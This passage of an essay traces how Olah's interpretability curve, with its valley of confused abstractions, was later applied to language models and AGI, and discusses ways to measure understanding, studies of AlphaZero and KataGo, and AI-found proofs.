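*Will AGI Learn Alien Concepts?*, an essay on the University of Chicago's existential-risk website, applies the graph to AGI. It reaches the curve through two arguments that don't depend on what Olah saw in an image classifier. There may be more useful concepts than the ones people have, and the world's basic structure may be quite unlike the everyday picture of it. Either would lead a strong system away from human concepts.

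The author thought that the final dip doesn't apply to every sort of concept. It is unlikely for dogs, tables and other things that people can see. A weak system may recognize dogs by muddled cues and a better one by roughly the features people use, but an even better one may find no way to improve on those features. The author considered alien concepts "very likely" in mathematics and fundamental physics. People have replaced their theories of matter many times since ancient Greece but have kept much the same concept of a dog.

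People also invent some concepts for a purpose, such as the pawn in chess. Nobody would think of sorting pieces of wood that way without the game. An AGI might invent many such concepts for activities that people have never thought about, which the author saw as another reason interpretability could break down.

New concepts may take more effort to use than old ones, as quantum mechanics would for calculating the path of a cannonball. But they can also save effort, as when a mathematician recognises a hard problem as a case of one already solved. The author expected the extra effort to matter less as systems become more capable.

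This is the most useful version of the forecast because it replaces one curve with several and can be tested within a single model. As a model passes human ability, its features for animals and furniture should stay readable while its features for advanced algebra become harder to explain. Comparing features within one model avoids most of the differences in size, design and training that spoil comparisons between models.

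The claim about dogs is the doubtful part. Ilyas and colleagues' networks recognised animals from patterns that people can't see, so there are other ways to identify a dog, and training would tend to favour them if they improved accuracy. People may also have thousands of words for objects only because they have spent so long looking at them. That would make the model's concepts easier to label without making them any more human.

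### From GPT-2 to "slowly crawling"

The 2022 post *Is the “Valley of Confused Abstractions” real?* tentatively applied the curve to language models, placing GPT-2 near the bottom of the valley.

Sergey Nikolenko was more definite in his 2025 essay for Synthesis AI. He introduced the graph as an intuition and wrote that human-level models "might eventually" learn crisp concepts. He then placed current AI on the graph, writing that "we are slowly crawling our way up the slope" out of the valley. He added that models get much harder to interpret between toy image networks and language models the size of GPT-4.

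These statements seem contradictory, since models climbing out of the valley should be getting easier to understand. Both could be true if today's models are past the lowest point but still less interpretable than toy networks, for example, if interpretability fell from 9 for a toy network to 2 at the bottom and has since risen to 4. But Nikolenko gave no estimate for the lowest point, so we can't tell whether this is the case.

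He may also have had two quantities in mind, the clarity of each concept in a model and the work of reverse engineering the model. He wrote that this work seems to grow with the model's size, which can happen even as the concepts become clearer. Or the "we" who are crawling may be researchers, since he went on to say that good tools and some luck can lead people up the slope. The movement would then be the field's progress over time, which the curve doesn't show.

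Nikolenko also described the muddled concepts in the valley as "alien", a word Olah used only for concepts past the peak. The difference matters because a stronger model's features may be easier to read if the current unreadable ones are poor substitutes for human concepts, but will probably be harder to read if the current ones are already cleaner than any human concept.

Readers of Wentworth's update on his plans for 2024 argued about model size more directly. One would bet weakly that larger models are harder to interpret, even apart from having more abilities to study. Another expected the larger of two equally capable models to have less superposition and be easier to interpret. These opinions are compatible because only the second holds capability fixed.

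Someone in the discussion asked how Claude 3 Opus would compare with Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Opus is generally thought to be the larger of these two Anthropic models, but Sonnet is newer and did better on most tests. A forecast based on size would therefore rank them in the opposite order from one based on capability.

Another reader compared models to cliffs. Small cliffs are easier to climb, but climbing tools might work better on big ones. If so, anyone who wants tools for big cliffs should test them on big cliffs and accept that no test climb will reach the top. The comparison separates how well the tools work from how hard the whole climb is, a distinction missing from Olah's vertical axis.

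### What changed between the drawing and the forecast

All the texts that use the graph keep its full shape, including the valley.

| Text | Where it puts existing models | What its author expected |
|---|---|---|
| The trainee's 2021 essay | Image classifiers in the valley | Clearer concepts near human level, then probably a decline that an overseer with AI help might offset |
| *Is the “Valley of Confused Abstractions” real?* | GPT-2 near the bottom, larger language models further along | Hoped that stronger language models would have crisper concepts |
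| *Will AGI Learn Alien Concepts?* | Some image recognition systems already using human-like features | Alien concepts very likely in mathematics and physics, unlikely for visible objects |
| Synthesis AI | Climbing out of the valley | Crisp concepts within reach, given the right tools |

Later writers mostly changed which systems the curve described. Olah's observations covered five kinds of image classifier, but within a few years others were applying the result to language models and AGI. Small language models had already turned out not to follow the pattern.

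The horizontal axis also changed. evhub wrote about model strength. The trainee wrote about scaling models up, which suggests size, and Nikolenko's phrase "slowly crawling" suggests time. Strength, size and time have increased together for much of the history of AI, so the change is easy to miss. But size is a poor substitute for strength when a smaller model outperforms a larger one, as InceptionV1 outperformed AlexNet.

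The wording also became firmer. evhub presented the post as a personal "take" on Olah's views and called the final decline a hypothesis. The trainee introduced the graph as a picture of how interpretability is likely to change, and wrote that models will become easier to understand again as they approach human level. The trainee had a new theoretical reason for the firmer wording but no new measurements of interpretability across model strengths, and the reason was itself a hypothesis that needed testing.

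Finally, writers began to say where today's systems are on the curve. Olah's claim was about which models are easier to understand than others. Placing GPT-2 at the bottom of the valley also requires knowing that both weaker and stronger language models are easier to understand. In 2022, researchers had evidence only for the weaker ones.

Researchers were still using the ideas behind the final slope in 2026. Colin and colleagues suggested that some vision models have "superhuman" features, and Pierucci and colleagues argued that language models might use distinctions that people have no concept for.

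### Is a rough forecast better than none?

Researchers have to decide whether to spend years on interpretability before there is a finished theory. The graph gives them a reason to persist when a weak model seems impossible to interpret, because more capable models may be easier to understand. It also gives them a reason to hurry, because interpretability may fall again as models improve further. If the natural abstraction hypothesis is even roughly right, it offers a plausible cause for the rise in interpretability.

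The forecast is also useful because it can be tested against a simpler one, that models get steadily harder to understand. Suppose someone considers the two forecasts equally likely and thinks that, on Olah's curve, the next model has an even chance of being easier or harder to understand than the last. A harder model would make the odds two to one in favour of the simpler forecast, while an easier one would refute it. Someone who states in advance which models should be easier to understand can therefore learn quite a lot from a few measurements.

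Most measurements so far count against the graph. Zimmermann and colleagues found that none of their nine vision models was easier to interpret than GoogLeNet. The early success that *The Story So Far* describes with artificially simple language models did not carry over to real ones.

Hendrycks and Hiscott (2025), in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability*, make the more basic objection that the field wrongly assumes people can understand a very large and complex system by explaining its parts. If they are right, a model can have perfectly crisp concepts and people will still not understand how it behaves, so understanding of the whole model may never peak, however capable models become.

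They wrote two months after Google DeepMind announced that it was lowering the priority of this kind of research. In the month between, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had predicted something like an MRI scan for AI within five to ten years. Both sides knew the published results and still disagreed about whether the work was succeeding, which makes it hard to believe that anyone could locate current models on a curve.

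The August 2023 forum post *Against almost every theory of impact of interpretability* doesn't use the graph, but it predicts that the training method will determine how alien a model's concepts are. On this view, a chatbot that learns from human writing should be much easier to oversee than a system that learns from scratch by trial and error. If that is right, companies partly choose how alien their systems become by choosing how to train them, and a forecast based on capability alone leaves out that choice.

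### Putting a unit on the vertical axis

Placing a current model on the curve requires a number for how well people understand it. A commenter on *Against almost every theory of impact of interpretability* suggested a demanding test in which researchers would build a working version of the model from their explanation, then estimate how much training computation the original would have needed to perform equally well. If the rebuilt version performed as well as the original would have with 90% of its training computation, their understanding would be scored at 90%.

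This is much stricter than it sounds. A language model's loss, which measures how badly it predicts text, falls very slowly as training computation grows. For illustration, suppose it follows

loss = constant × (computation)^(−0.05)

If the rebuilt version's loss is 2% higher than the original's, it performs as well as a model trained with about 67% of the computation. If its loss is 10% higher, it matches a model trained with 15%. An explanation that seems to account for nearly everything may therefore leave out most of what the last stages of training achieved. The commenter thought that even the celebrated work on curve detectors would score well under 10%.

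An explanation that passed would also be long. The commenter guessed that human concepts could make it at most about 1,000 times shorter than the model. For a model with a trillion parameters, that would still leave at least 100 million words, or some 200,000 pages. Researchers could store and query such an explanation, but no one could read it all.

A measure like this would make it possible to plot the curve for language models, but it would leave open how to measure capability, the horizontal axis. Combining a model's uneven abilities into one score would hide the pattern that *Will AGI Learn Alien Concepts?* predicts. It makes more sense to ask whether a model is past human level in a particular subject, such as chess or algebra, and whether its concepts there are harder to explain than its concepts elsewhere.

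### What people got out of AlphaZero

Researchers have begun to study that question in chess. *Against almost every theory of impact of interpretability* criticised the 2021 study of AlphaZero for looking only for concepts that Stockfish, a conventional chess program, already used, and so teaching people nothing new about the game. Like Filan, it pointed out that Go players learn from a program's moves and not from its weights. It compared hoping to learn new truths from weights to hoping to learn category theory by reverse engineering the brain of the mathematician Terence Tao.

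The author also argued against microscope AI in general. If some knowledge isn't already in human writing, a system will probably have to act and experiment to find it. But a microscope AI isn't supposed to act, so it could never have the knowledge that people most want from it.

Schut and colleagues' experiment with four grandmasters, published later that year, answers part of this. AlphaZero got its knowledge by acting, but the researchers examined the network after it had finished learning. A system trained as an agent can therefore be studied later without being used as one. Training a strong agent is still dangerous, but the knowledge it gains is accessible in principle.

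The criticism about moves is stronger. The grandmasters learned from positions and analysis, as players normally do, and never looked at activations. The researchers looked inside the network to help choose which positions to show them. This use of interpretability is more modest than reading knowledge directly out of a network, though it still required a concept that people could locate inside the network.

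The 2021 study found human chess concepts in AlphaZero, which also counts against the idea that training from scratch makes concepts alien. The finding is good evidence for natural abstractions, at least in a small world with fixed rules.

A system whose performance puts it at the right-hand end of the graph can still have the kind of faulty concept that the graph places in the valley. In 2022, Tony Wang and colleagues trained opponents that used fairly simple strategies to beat KataGo, a Go program that plays far above human level. The best known of these strategies works because KataGo misjudges groups of stones that form a ring.

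### Proofs that nobody had found

AI systems now prove theorems that mathematicians had tried to prove for decades. That doesn't by itself put them on the final slope, even though *Will AGI Learn Alien Concepts?* expects alien concepts most in mathematics. A program can beat people at a problem without having any alien concepts. In 1996, William McCune's program EQP proved the Robbins conjecture, a question in algebra that had been open since the 1930s. EQP searched through a vast number of equations by rules that McCune had written. It was beyond human level on that one problem, and it was also very transparent.

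Neural networks are harder to judge. In May 2025, Google DeepMind announced AlphaEvolve, a system in which language models repeatedly write and improve programs. It found a way to multiply two four-by-four matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, where applying a well-known 1969 method takes 49. Anyone can confirm that the new method works by writing out the algebra, but the algebra doesn't show how the language models found it. They could have used a new concept or made a great many attempts with old ones.

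A proof, like a Go move, is something the system produces, while the graph is about what happens inside the system. Mathematicians may learn a lot from an AI's proof while the network remains opaque, just as Go players learned a lot from the programs' moves. A proof in entirely familiar terms could also come from a network that chose each step using some measure of how promising it was that no mathematician has a name for.

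To find out, researchers could repeat the chess experiment on a theorem prover. They would look for directions in its activations that predict which step it tries next, set aside those that match known mathematical ideas, and collect examples of the rest. If mathematicians choose better steps in new proofs after studying the examples, the examples show a concept that was unfamiliar but learnable. A failure would be harder to interpret, since the examples might be poor or the direction might only be noise.

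Mathematics would be a good place to encounter alien concepts first. A computer can check a formal proof, so people can rely on the result without understanding the system that found it. An AI's advice on a company's strategy or a country's defence can't be checked this way, so people would have to understand the reasoning or trust it blindly.
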